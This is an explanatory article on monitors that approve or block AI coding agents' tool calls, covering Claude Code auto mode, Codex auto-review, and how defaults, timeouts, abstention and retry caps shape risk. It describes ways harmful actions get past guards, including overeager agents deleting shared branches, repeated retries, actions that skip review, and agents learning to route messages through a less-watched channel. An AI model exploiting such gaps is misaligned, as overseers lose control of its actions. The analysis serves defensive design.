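# Uncertain verdicts, timeouts and defaults as weak points of AI action monitors

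## What an action monitor decides, and when it gives no decision

An action monitor, or guard, checks what an AI agent is about to do and allows or blocks it. The guard may be a short program, a second AI model or a person reading a prompt. Its decision on an action is called a verdict. Developers began to automate the job when language models started to edit files and run commands, because people who must approve every step soon stop reading the prompts. An automated guard can give a wrong verdict or none at all. If it gives none, another rule determines whether the action runs.

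A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop inside an ordinary program, the harness, which offers the model tools for actions such as reading files or running commands in the computer's shell. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and lets the model continue. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) defines a tool call as the identifier of a tool plus its arguments, for example "run a shell command" and the command itself. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes tools as the means by which agents cause side effects. The natural place for a guard is therefore between the model's request and the harness's response, before anything outside the conversation has changed.

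### One tool call, from proposal to execution

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from the company's log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in git, the version-control system that most programmers use. Branches can sit on a programmer's own machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

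Anthropic's answer to cases like this is auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. The company announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that this would be the standard setting on several of its plans from August of that year.

The agent's first proposal in the branch case, to list what is on the server, is harmless, and a fixed rule can pass it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies its rules in a fixed order and the first match wins. Rules that the user has written to allow, deny or ask about particular actions come first. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory then go through automatically, with a few exceptions such as changes to the agent's own configuration. Everything else, with few exceptions, goes to the classifier. That includes the deletion,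 unless the user has written a narrow rule that happens to match it. (A broad rule that allows every shell command would match too, but auto mode suspends such rules, since otherwise the classifier would never see the most damaging commands.)

The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose and the tools' outputs so that neither a persuasive excuse from the agent nor hostile text in a file can sway the result. The classifier has to establish what the command would do and whether the user authorised it. In the case of the branches, the command would clearly delete them from a shared server, which may be impossible to reverse. Authorisation is harder to judge. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a request to clean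 up does not cover a batch deletion. Similarly, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push (which overwrites the history on the server), but "force-push this branch" does.

So the verdict is to block, and the harness does not run the command. Instead of the tool's result, the agent receives the refusal, a reason, and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. It might then ask the user which branches they meant. If the verdict had been to allow the command, the harness would have run it at once.

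*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* formalizes the same cycle. Let s be the current state of everything the policy depends on, and t the proposed call. A transition function Δ gives the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t), and a policy Π maps that state to a verdict. If Π(s′) = Block, the guard discards s′ and the state stays s. Otherwise the harness runs the call and the state becomes s′.

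The decision depends heavily on Δ, the effect of the call, which the guard often cannot determine from the text of a shell command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a build command that deletes only disposable files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file inside each project defines what "clean" means. Likewise, the text of a command to delete a branch does not show whether a colleague still needs the branch.

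### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A guard's miss rate, which security papers also call the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions it allows. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. The counts below come from Anthropic's tests of auto mode. The first two rows follow from percentages in the company's engineering account. The last row comes from the August announcement, for which Anthropic ran auto mode on the dangerous commands it had shown to paid testers.

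| Actions tested | Allowed | Blocked | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls from staff sessions | about 9,960 | about 40 | false-positive rate 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | about 9 | about 43 | miss rate 17% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 116 | 937 | miss rate 11% |

The two rates have different denominators, so pooling them is misleading. Over the first two rows together, the guard was right 99.5% of the time, yet it let through roughly one in six harmful actions. The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval from about 9% to about 30%. The lower figure in the last row doesn't necessarily mean that the guard improved. Anthropic had been revising auto mode in the months between the tests, but the commands in that test were also different and chosen to be clearly dangerous, and a miss rate depends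 on the actions tested as well as on the guard.

A monitor can err by releasing an unauthorised action or by refusing an authorised one, and designers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Better tuning helps, but *Kairos* (2026) gives a reason to think it will not remove the problem. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where the agent's information came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on the user's intent, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only release or refuse must therefore err in one direction or the other. In *Kairos*, the monitor can also hold an effect back and release it later.

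### Five ways to end without a sound verdict

Both error rates presuppose that the guard answered. An action on which it reaches no verdict is an undecided case, and the rule that settles such a case is the default. There is always a default, even if nobody wrote one down, because the harness will either run the call or not. The branch deletion could go undecided in any of these ways:

- The guard abstains. It cannot tell whether "old branches" includes the ones on the server, and it reports that it is unsure. A person or a stronger model then decides, if the designer has provided one, and otherwise the default does.
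- The guard answers too late. The harness stops waiting after some fixed time, and its timeout rule settles the matter (in Claude Code, by denying the action).
- The guard returns an error, or an answer that the harness cannot read. The harness's error-handling code settles it. Unreadable answers are not always rare: in the tests of *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), the guard model PolicyGuard gave invalid output on 67 of 160 inputs, under a limit of four tokens (word fragments) per answer.
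- The guard never sees the action. An earlier rule has already passed the call, or the deletion happens inside a script that the guard did not read. Whatever let the action past the guard settles it, which in practice means that it runs.
- The guard judges something that then changes. It approves the deletion of a branch that nobody has touched for a year, and a colleague adds new work to the branch before the command runs. The old verdict settles it unless the harness checks again.

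In the last of these cases, the monitor gives a verdict, but not on what actually happens. Security engineers call this flaw TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use", and the interval in which the change can occur is the check-to-use gap.

The cases also differ in whether the harness can detect a problem. When a guard abstains, times out or fails, the harness can detect that it has no answer and apply a rule written for that case. Claude Code also shows the user different notices for a call it stopped because it had no usable answer and a call the classifier judged unsafe, according to Anthropic's guide. This distinction is useful because a missing verdict is not evidence that the action was dangerous. But when a call bypasses the guard or changes after approval, the harness detects no missing answer and continues as normal.

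### Principles from the 1970s

Designers of shared computers worked through much of this half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine at the same time, and the threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

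Anderson concluded from the second requirement that any programs for which the system suspends the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. His example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that confinement for most of the operating system's own work, including work on a user's behalf. The operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. By the same reasoning, any tool or script exempt from an agent's guard takes on part of the guard's job.

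A language model used as a classifier fails the requirement of complete testing much more badly than GCOS III did. Designers can hope to build only the mechanism around the classifier, which intercepts calls and applies the default, to something like Anderson's standard. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses this design. It intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the core of the operating system, before they take effect. A fixed profile decides the cases it covers, and a language model decides the rest. However good this mechanism is, a guard for agents has to work out permissions from a sentence like "clean up old branches", whereas Anderson's 1972 monitor looked them up in a table that somebody had filled in.

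Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles, two of which bear directly on undecided cases. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed since. The branch that gains new work after its deletion was approved presents a similar problem.

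Complete mediation is harder to achieve than to claim. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that the author's agent operating system mediated all 123 paths. A new count found 59 paths from agents to the system, 43 of which passed through a check.

The other principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser. They argued that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, which people notice quickly, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in ordinary use. By this reasoning, a guard should block any action it cannot decide on. The user who wanted the branches deleted will soon see that they are still there, but a colleague may not miss a deleted branch for weeks. Saltzer and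 Schroeder treated the eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and saw a violation as a reason to review the design carefully.

### Where dangerous actions come from

How much an undecided case matters depends partly on why the agent proposed the action. Anthropic names four sources of dangerous actions, any of which could produce the same deletion command. An overeager agent knows the user wants a tidier project and tries to help by deleting branches it was never told to touch. An agent can also make an honest mistake about the reach of an action, for instance by assuming a shared branch is its own. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output that the agent reads, to redirect it from the user's task to the attacker's. A misaligned model pursues its own goal, which the deletion serves.

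Anthropic's engineers wrote in the same account that they did not then see misalignment in practice, although they evaluate every model for it before release. They tuned the classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because they had real examples of both. All 52 harmful actions in the table are overeager ones, so the 17% is not a miss rate for injected or misaligned behaviour. Ordinary vague instructions give agents many chances to overreach or make honest mistakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests whether agents stay on the intended target and within scope in 69 tasks modelled on real operations work, with deliberately underspecified instructions. The tasks on destroying data are based on the deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017.

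Overeagerness and honest mistakes involve no adversary. A well-meant but harmful deletion may coincide with a timeout, but the agent is not trying to cause one. Abstention is a partial exception, because a vague request makes the mistake more likely and also makes the action harder to judge. Prompt injection involves an outside attacker, and a misaligned agent would itself be an adversary. Either could have a reason to favour the actions on which the guard is slow, unsure or absent. The frequency of timeouts in everyday use would then be a poor guide to how often a harmful action will meet one.

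## Why average error rates mislead when the actor can choose the case

Suppose a guard misses 5% of harmful actions and gives no answer on 1% of all actions, and the harness runs whatever the guard leaves undecided. If harmful actions go undecided no more often than other actions do, the missing answers add little risk. They can add a great deal if an actor, meaning an outside attacker or the agent itself, can bring them about. The argument has four premises:

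1. Some actions get no reliable verdict from the guard.
2. A default settles those actions.
3. The default lets through a larger share of harmful actions than a verdict would.
4. The actor can influence which actions the default settles.

If all four hold, safety depends mostly on the default, and the guard's average error rate is a poor guide to it.

### What the default adds to the miss rate

Let u be the share of harmful actions that go undecided, m the guard's miss rate on the ones it does decide, and d the rate at which the default allows undecided ones. Then:

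share of harmful actions that pass = (1 − u)m + ud

If a guard leaves 1% of harmful actions undecided (u), misses 5% of those it judges (m) and lets every undecided action through (d = 100%), the share that passes is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 5.95%. On average, about 0.6 of ten harmful actions pass, mostly because of the guard's ordinary misses. If all ten go undecided, all ten pass, even though the guard is as accurate as before on the actions it judges.

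Only u changed between the two cases. The formula uses the value of u for harmful actions, which a log of mostly harmless work does not show.

The same formula can be written as m + u(d − m), which makes it clearer that undecided cases raise the risk only if d is larger than m. With m at 5%, the share of harmful actions that pass is:

| Harmful actions that go undecided | Default allows all | Default allows 5% | Default allows none |
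|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95% | 5% | 4.95% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 0% |

An actor with full control over u can raise the share to the larger of m and d. If the default allows everything, this worst case is 100%, and cutting the classifier's miss rate from 5% to 1% does not lower it.

The miss rate is an average over kinds of action, so it has a milder form of the same weakness. According to Anthropic, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. On attacks that the safety company Apollo Research built to find the classifier's weak points, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warned against reading the 7% as the rate on real traffic. An actor who can't cause a missing verdict may still be able to favour the kinds of action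 that the guard misses most often.

### What would defeat each premise

Many actions get no verdict because they skip review by design. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks its actions can reach, and a second agent reviews its requests to go outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The sandbox limits the damage those actions can do, so the lack of review isn't necessarily alarming, but the reviewer's accuracy applies to only 7% of what the agent did.

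The argument is much weaker if undecided cases stay rare even when someone is trying to cause them, but a 1% rate in ordinary use doesn't establish that they will.

The second premise is true of any harness, but a designer can still be wrong about which default applies. As of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*, Claude Code denied an action if the classifier's answer was unreadable. If the conversation had outgrown the classifier's input limit, it asked the user for approval in an interactive session. So d is zero in the first case and the rate at which users approve harmful actions in the second.

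That rate can be high. The paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so d was about 86%. Auto mode allowed 11% of the same commands. On these figures, asking a person is a much laxer default than using the classifier's verdict, even though it sounds strict.

The third premise fails when the default is truly strict. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a guard for robots controlled by a language model, specifies that missing fields, out-of-date state and errors in the policy checker all lead to rejection. The exception is a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping motion, which an operator can authorise in advance. With d at zero, an actor who forces a missing verdict only gets the harmful action stopped. This interrupts work, which may be exactly what an attacker wants.

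Research on classifiers that may abstain often assumes a strict default. *Playing it Safe* (2019) defines adversarial error as the share of inputs on which an adversary can cause a wrong label without the classifier abstaining. By that measure, a guard that abstains on every attack has a perfect score. That score is fair if abstention stops the action, but if the default is to allow, the guard stops none of the attacks.

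The fourth premise holds only if the actor has some control over how the check ends and, usually, some way to learn what works. Developers can limit this feedback. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in most sessions the agent now gets the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written explanation. Codex, by contrast, returns the reviewer's reasons. It also reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The reviewer's reasons are useful to a well-meaning agent. Trębacz and colleagues reported that Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of denials.

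Withholding the reasons for a monitor's verdicts probably slows an agent's learning rather than preventing it, because the agent can nearly always see whether its command ran. An attacker who has studied the monitor beforehand may not need feedback.

### Chance, selection and deliberate choice

Harmful actions can go undecided by chance. If each of ten harmful actions independently has a 1% chance of going undecided, the probability that at least one does is just under 10%, and the probability that three or more do is about one in 9,000. A defender who finds three of ten undecided should therefore look for a cause. The cause may be innocent. For instance, destructive commands may tend to appear in long scripts, which take longer to check.

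Harmful attempts can also become concentrated in undecided cases through selection, without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent's harmful attempts start with the numbers above, and each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to how often it passes. Undecided attempts always pass and decided ones pass 5% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds of an attempt being undecided by d/m, which is 20. The undecided share rises from 1% to 17%, then 80%, then 99%. Real training moves in much smaller steps and rewards many other things, so only the direction of this shift applies to it. With a strict default, the same process would push attempts away from undecided cases.

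This is an instance of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average of a trait z is Cov(w, z)/w̄, where w is the factor by which selection multiplies each variant and w̄ is its average. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the equation for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The paper's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in the language models trained for the study, including traits the reward did not target. A habit of producing calls that the guard cannot read could spread like this if it happened to correlate with finishing the task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

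*Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* (Liu and Xia, 2026) reports a toy experiment closely related to the argument here. One learned agent saw which of four targets was correct and sent one of eight symbols to another agent, which had to name the target. The sender could use a public route that delivered 98% of messages, or a "shadow" route that delivered 84% and carried a small extra penalty. After 2,000 rounds of training without a monitor, the agents had learned a working code and sent about 14% of messages by the shadow route.

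Liu and Xia then added a monitor that learned to read the messages and penalized the agents when it succeeded. It inspected up to 95% of messages on the public route but at most 15% on the shadow route. The agents experienced the penalties but were never told these rates. After 4,000 more rounds, the shadow route carried 84% of messages in one batch of 20 runs and 71% in a second batch, and the receiver still named the target correctly about 91% of the time.

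At the highest inspection rates, switching routes reduced expected penalties by up to 0.64 points per message, against roughly 0.19 points in fees and lost messages. The monitor was about 90% accurate. When it could cover both routes equally, the shadow share was only 26% to 27%, although the agents kept communicating. The uneven coverage drew the messages away, and a more accurate detector with the same coverage would not have removed the incentive to switch.

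The result is limited because both routes were available from the start and the monitor imposed a penalty instead of blocking. But nothing in the set-up gave the agents a goal of avoiding oversight. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that language models can also learn to evade a monitor whose output feeds into their reward. *Norms at a Price* (2026) concludes more generally that training against detected failures selects for passing detection rather than for compliance, though it may still produce compliant models.

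An attacker or a misaligned model that knows which calls go unchecked can exploit one on its first attempt, without training or repeated failures, however rare such calls are. Trębacz and colleagues accept this limit for Codex, writing that nobody should treat the reviewer as protection against a scheming model, which could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. Stricter defaults and wider coverage help against a single well-chosen action, but limits on retries don't.

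### Why guards cap repeated tries

An agent can also select the case within a single session by trying until something passes. Codex's main agent is under pressure to complete its task and may treat the approval boundary as another obstacle, which is one reason OpenAI stops it after repeated denials. If the monitor has a miss rate of m and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With a 5% miss rate, that chance is 14% after three attempts, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. With the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on overeager actions, it would be 43% after three and 98% after twenty.

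Stopping at the first denial would hold the risk to a single attempt, but then every false positive would end a session. Both companies therefore allow some retries:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials over a longer period | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What resets the count in a row | any allowed action | any result other than a denial |
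| What happens at the cap | the user gets permission prompts again | the turn ends |

The longer count is necessary because normal work keeps resetting the shorter one. Codex's version limits how many denials can occur close together in a turn, so a long turn can contain more than ten in total. Neither cap counts attempts across sessions, which matters for an organisation that runs thousands of them.

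At the cap, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, but the testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands. A person prompted after several blocks may be more careful than testers who met one dangerous command among routine ones, though the study did not examine this. For unattended runs, Anthropic's original design ended the process at the cap. In the current version, according to Anthropic, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working, so the cap no longer ends its attempts. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the guard permanently blocks the call and sends a person the full history once the agent has used up its retries.

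The 14% and 64% figures hold only if attempts are independent and equally likely to pass, which they often aren't. If the agent repeats nearly the same command, the guard will probably give the same verdict. In the extreme case, where 5% of harmful actions always pass and the rest never do, twenty attempts at the same action are no more likely to succeed than one.

Most real cases probably lie in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of success as varying from case to case according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. The average chance that all n attempts fail is then the product of (β + i)/(α + β + i) for i from 0 to n − 1. With α = 0.2 and β = 3.8, chosen here to keep the average chance of success at 5%, the chance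 that at least one attempt succeeds is 12% after three attempts. After twenty it is 32%, half what the simple formula gives.

Variation between cases always lowers the figure in this way, as long as attempts at each case are independent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the effect. The chance of total failure on a single case shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many cases shrinks much more slowly because the hard ones remain. The correction is large in practice. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per case to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

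The simple formula also understates the risk when an agent or attacker learns from each refusal and makes better attempts, because the attempts are then not independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, in some cases because the user had approved a similar action earlier. One approval may therefore make later misses more likely.

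A single success rate fits the data from a public prompt-injection contest poorly. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 failed submissions before their first success against a text classifier, 159 against a detector called TaskTracker and 506 against a language model acting as judge. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. The actual standard deviations were 426, 519 and 948, roughly two to five times the averages. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends reporting results both per attempt and cumulatively, and stating how varied the attempts were.

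False positives are not independent either. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's infrastructure. The same missing fact can trigger the same false alarm every time, so three false positives in a row can be far more likely than the roughly 6 in 100 million that a 0.4% rate would imply if they were independent. A tripped cap is good evidence that something is wrong, but the problem is often only the configuration.

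### Reporting each way a call can end

With more than one kind of undecided case, the formula becomes a sum: for each way a call can end, multiply the share of harmful actions that end that way by the share of those that run. A developer would therefore have to report three numbers for each ending: how often it occurs, how many of all the actions that end that way run (the allow rate), and how many of the harmful ones run (the miss rate). OpenAI's published figures for Codex go part of the way:

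| How the call ended | Frequency | Allow rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 of 10,000 | 100% | 100%, within the sandbox's limits |
| Reviewer gave a verdict | 720 of 10,000 | 99% | 9.7% on synthetic overeager actions, 0.7% on synthetic prompt injections |
| Reviewer timed out or failed | no entry | no entry | no entry |

The reviewer's 99% allow rate is compatible with its 9.7% miss rate because almost everything it reviews is harmless. The 0.7% figure covers only three categories of attack. It rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues thought many of the extra misses were not serious enough to block.

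Counting stopped calls by cause also prevents misreadings of what a guard stopped. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a guard that checks tool calls against formal rules, separates calls that broke a rule from calls stopped by an error. In runs with no attack, 9,431 of the 15,291 stopped calls lacked authority or approval, as expected in a deployment restricted to reading. The medical tasks needed separate treatment because the guard had refused to register the patient. Most later calls failed because no such patient existed, so a single total would have counted that one refusal many times.

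Ordinary traffic cannot show how often harmful actions get through when the guard reaches no decision, because such cases are too rare. If 1% of 10,000 calls go undecided, that leaves 100 cases, perhaps none of them harmful. Testers can measure this rate by replaying known harmful actions while deliberately making the guard time out, return nonsense or go offline, and recording which actions the harness runs. A few trials per type of failure should be enough to identify the default if it is a fixed rule in the code, but if undecided calls go to a person, the test needs many people and realistic prompts.

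## Abstention as a third verdict

Abstention is the only undecided case that is deliberate, unlike a timeout or a crash. The designer chooses when the guard should decline to decide. Researchers in pattern recognition have studied this choice since the 1950s under the name "classification with a reject option". "Reject" there means that the classifier gives no answer, not that it blocks the action.

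### Chow's rule

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and a reject option lets it return no category. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rule for using the option.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for abstaining. If the classifier's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − p. Abstaining is better when c < 1 − p, or equivalently p < 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the classifier should answer only if p is at least 0.8. With two categories, p is always at least 0.5, so abstaining never lowers the expected penalty once c reaches 0.5.

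*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the abstention rule, which works for any set of losses. The classifier calculates the expected loss of each possible answer and chooses the answer with the lowest, but abstains if that loss is higher than the loss from abstaining.

The probabilities in the rule are estimates, but they don't need to be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. But errors close to the threshold can change the decision. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and a separate threshold for each category can do better.

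*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous if it could reasonably belong to more than one category, and novel if it is unlike anything in the training data. For a guard, a deletion that follows a request to "clean up old branches" is ambiguous, while a command for a tool released last week is novel. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity but is less reliable for novelty, because a classifier may assign a high probability to an answer it has no good basis for.

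### The risk-coverage curve

A stricter threshold means fewer answers and, if the confidence scores are any good, fewer mistakes among them. The risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, but for a guard the word usually means the share of actions it examines, so "answer rate" is clearer here. Risk is the average loss over the answers given, which is their error rate if every mistake has a loss of 1.

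Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the curve for a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories:

| Answer rate | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 6.5% |
| 96% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 79% | 0.9% |

To choose a threshold, they ranked labelled examples by the network's confidence and searched for the point where a statistical bound on the error rate met their target. The bound holds with 99.9% probability if future inputs come from the same source as the examples.

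The method only needs scores that rank likely mistakes lowest. The choice of score can matter a lot. On a harder image test, with the answer rate at 60%, one score gave an error rate of 10% and another gave more than 20%. A score with no information about mistakes would give the same error rate at every answer rate, as would abstaining at random.

A designer can also limit errors or abstentions instead of setting a penalty for abstaining. Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule has the same form whether one fixes the penalty, the highest acceptable error rate or the lowest acceptable answer rate. The classifier answers the inputs with the lowest expected loss and abstains on the rest, though it may have to choose at random for inputs exactly at the threshold. This is useful when the designer doesn't know what a review costs but knows that the staff can do fifty a day.

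### A guard with unequal costs

An error rate treats a miss and a false positive as equally bad, which is rarely right for a guard. Suppose instead that allowing a harmful action costs 100, blocking a harmless one costs 1, and sending an action to a reviewer who is always right costs 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show how the rule changes. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, the expected costs are:

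| Probability of harm (p) | Allow (100p) | Block (1 − p) | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.2 | allow |
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | review |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | review |
| 90% | 90 | 0.1 | 0.2 | block |

Suppose a missed harmful action has a loss of 100, a false positive has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of 0.2, and let p be the probability that an action is harmful. Allowing the action has a lower expected loss than a review when 100p < 0.2, so the guard should allow actions below a 0.2% probability of harm. Blocking has a lower expected loss than a review when 1 − p < 0.2, so the guard should block actions above 80%. It should send everything in between to the reviewer. More generally, if the losses from a miss, a false positive and a review are H, B and r, the thresholds are r/H and 1 − r/B. Doubling H halves the first threshold and doesn't change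 the second.

Without a reviewer, the guard would switch from allowing to blocking at p = 1/101, or about 1%. Most of the range sent to the reviewer, from 1% to 80%, therefore consists of actions the guard would otherwise have blocked. The reviewer prevents some harm, but also lets a lot of legitimate work proceed.

If reviewers have time for only a few actions, they should get the ones that the guard rates about 99% likely to be safe, rather than the ones closest to 50%. If blocking a safe action carries a loss of 1 and allowing a harmful one carries a loss of 100, then at 99% both allowing and blocking have an expected loss of about 1. At 50%, blocking has an expected loss of only 0.5, so a review can prevent less.

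The guard's estimates must be very accurate for these thresholds to work. A developer would need about 1,500 randomly chosen examples, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that a group of actions has a harm rate below 0.2%. If the guard estimates a 0.1% chance of harm when the true chance is 1%, it allows the action at an expected cost of 1 instead of sending it for review at a cost of 0.2. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that exact probabilities are unavailable in practice and that the costs usually are too. Reviewers also make mistakes, which add to the cost of a review beyond the time it takes.

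### What changes under attack

Many guards are language models, and a designer may get a confidence estimate by asking the model how sure it is that an action is harmful. Text that can sway the model's verdict may also sway this estimate. An attacker could try to lower the estimate for a harmful action until the guard allows it, or raise the estimates for harmless actions until work stops or the reviewers are overloaded.

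A review band makes the first of these harder, because the attacker in the example above has to bring the estimate below 0.2% instead of 1%. But this is only a modest obstacle if the estimate is easy to move. *Playing it Safe* notes that many proposed detectors of manipulated inputs failed against attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together. Statistical guarantees like Geifman and El-Yaniv's don't help, because an attacker's inputs don't come from the same source as the labelled examples.

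If the harness runs actions on which the guard abstains, the third verdict makes an attack easier. Suppose the guard estimates a 90% probability of harm for a harmful action, and abstains when its estimate is below 80% but not close to zero. The attacker only has to get the estimate below 80% for the action to run, whereas an "allow" verdict would require getting it almost to zero.

Even with a safe default, abstention worsens a classifier's performance in ordinary use. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves this for a classifier with two categories. The proof keeps the boundary between the categories fixed and adds a region of inputs on which the classifier abstains. The paper's nominal error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. Its adversarial error, much like the one in *Playing it Safe*,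 counts only wrong answers to manipulated inputs.

Enlarging the abstention region raises the nominal error, because some ordinary inputs that used to get a right answer now get none, and lowers the adversarial error, because some manipulated inputs that used to get a wrong answer now get none. Let A₀ and A₁ be the parts added to the region on either side of the boundary, let f₀ and f₁ be the distributions of ordinary inputs in the two categories, let g₀ and g₁ be the distributions of manipulated inputs, and let p₀ and p₁ be how common the categories are. The nominal error rises by p₀∫f₀ over A₀ plus p₁∫f₁ over A₁. The adversarial error falls by p₀∫g₀ over A₁ plus p₁∫g₁ over A₀, with the added parts swapped because this sum counts wrong answers removed rather than right ones.

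The proof holds for any starting region, however it is chosen, but it only compares that region with a larger one that contains it, so it doesn't show that robustness always reduces performance. If two regions only overlap, one can be better on both measures. In the *Playing it Safe* experiments, for instance, a network that learned to classify and abstain at the same time had lower errors of both kinds than one that abstained on everything near its boundary. The result also depends on the definitions, which penalize abstaining on ordinary inputs but not on manipulated ones. An attacker who adapts to the larger region may cancel the gain in robustness, but can't do better than before. The larger region lowers nominal performance only by leaving more inputs unanswered, without adding wrong answers. For a guard, this would mean more reviews, or more blocked work if abstention means blocking.

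Letting a classifier abstain on manipulated inputs without penalty is hard to justify when the attacker wants to cause a nuisance. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot read a slightly altered speed-limit sign, so a human has to step in. The paper therefore gives rejecting an unaltered input a penalty of 1, the same as a wrong answer, and reduces the penalty for rejection as the disturbance grows. One version of this penalty is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, where r is the size of the disturbance, ε is the largest disturbance considered and t sets how quickly the penalty falls. The classifier's loss on an input is the largest penalty an attacker can cause within that limit, through either a wrong answer or a rejection.

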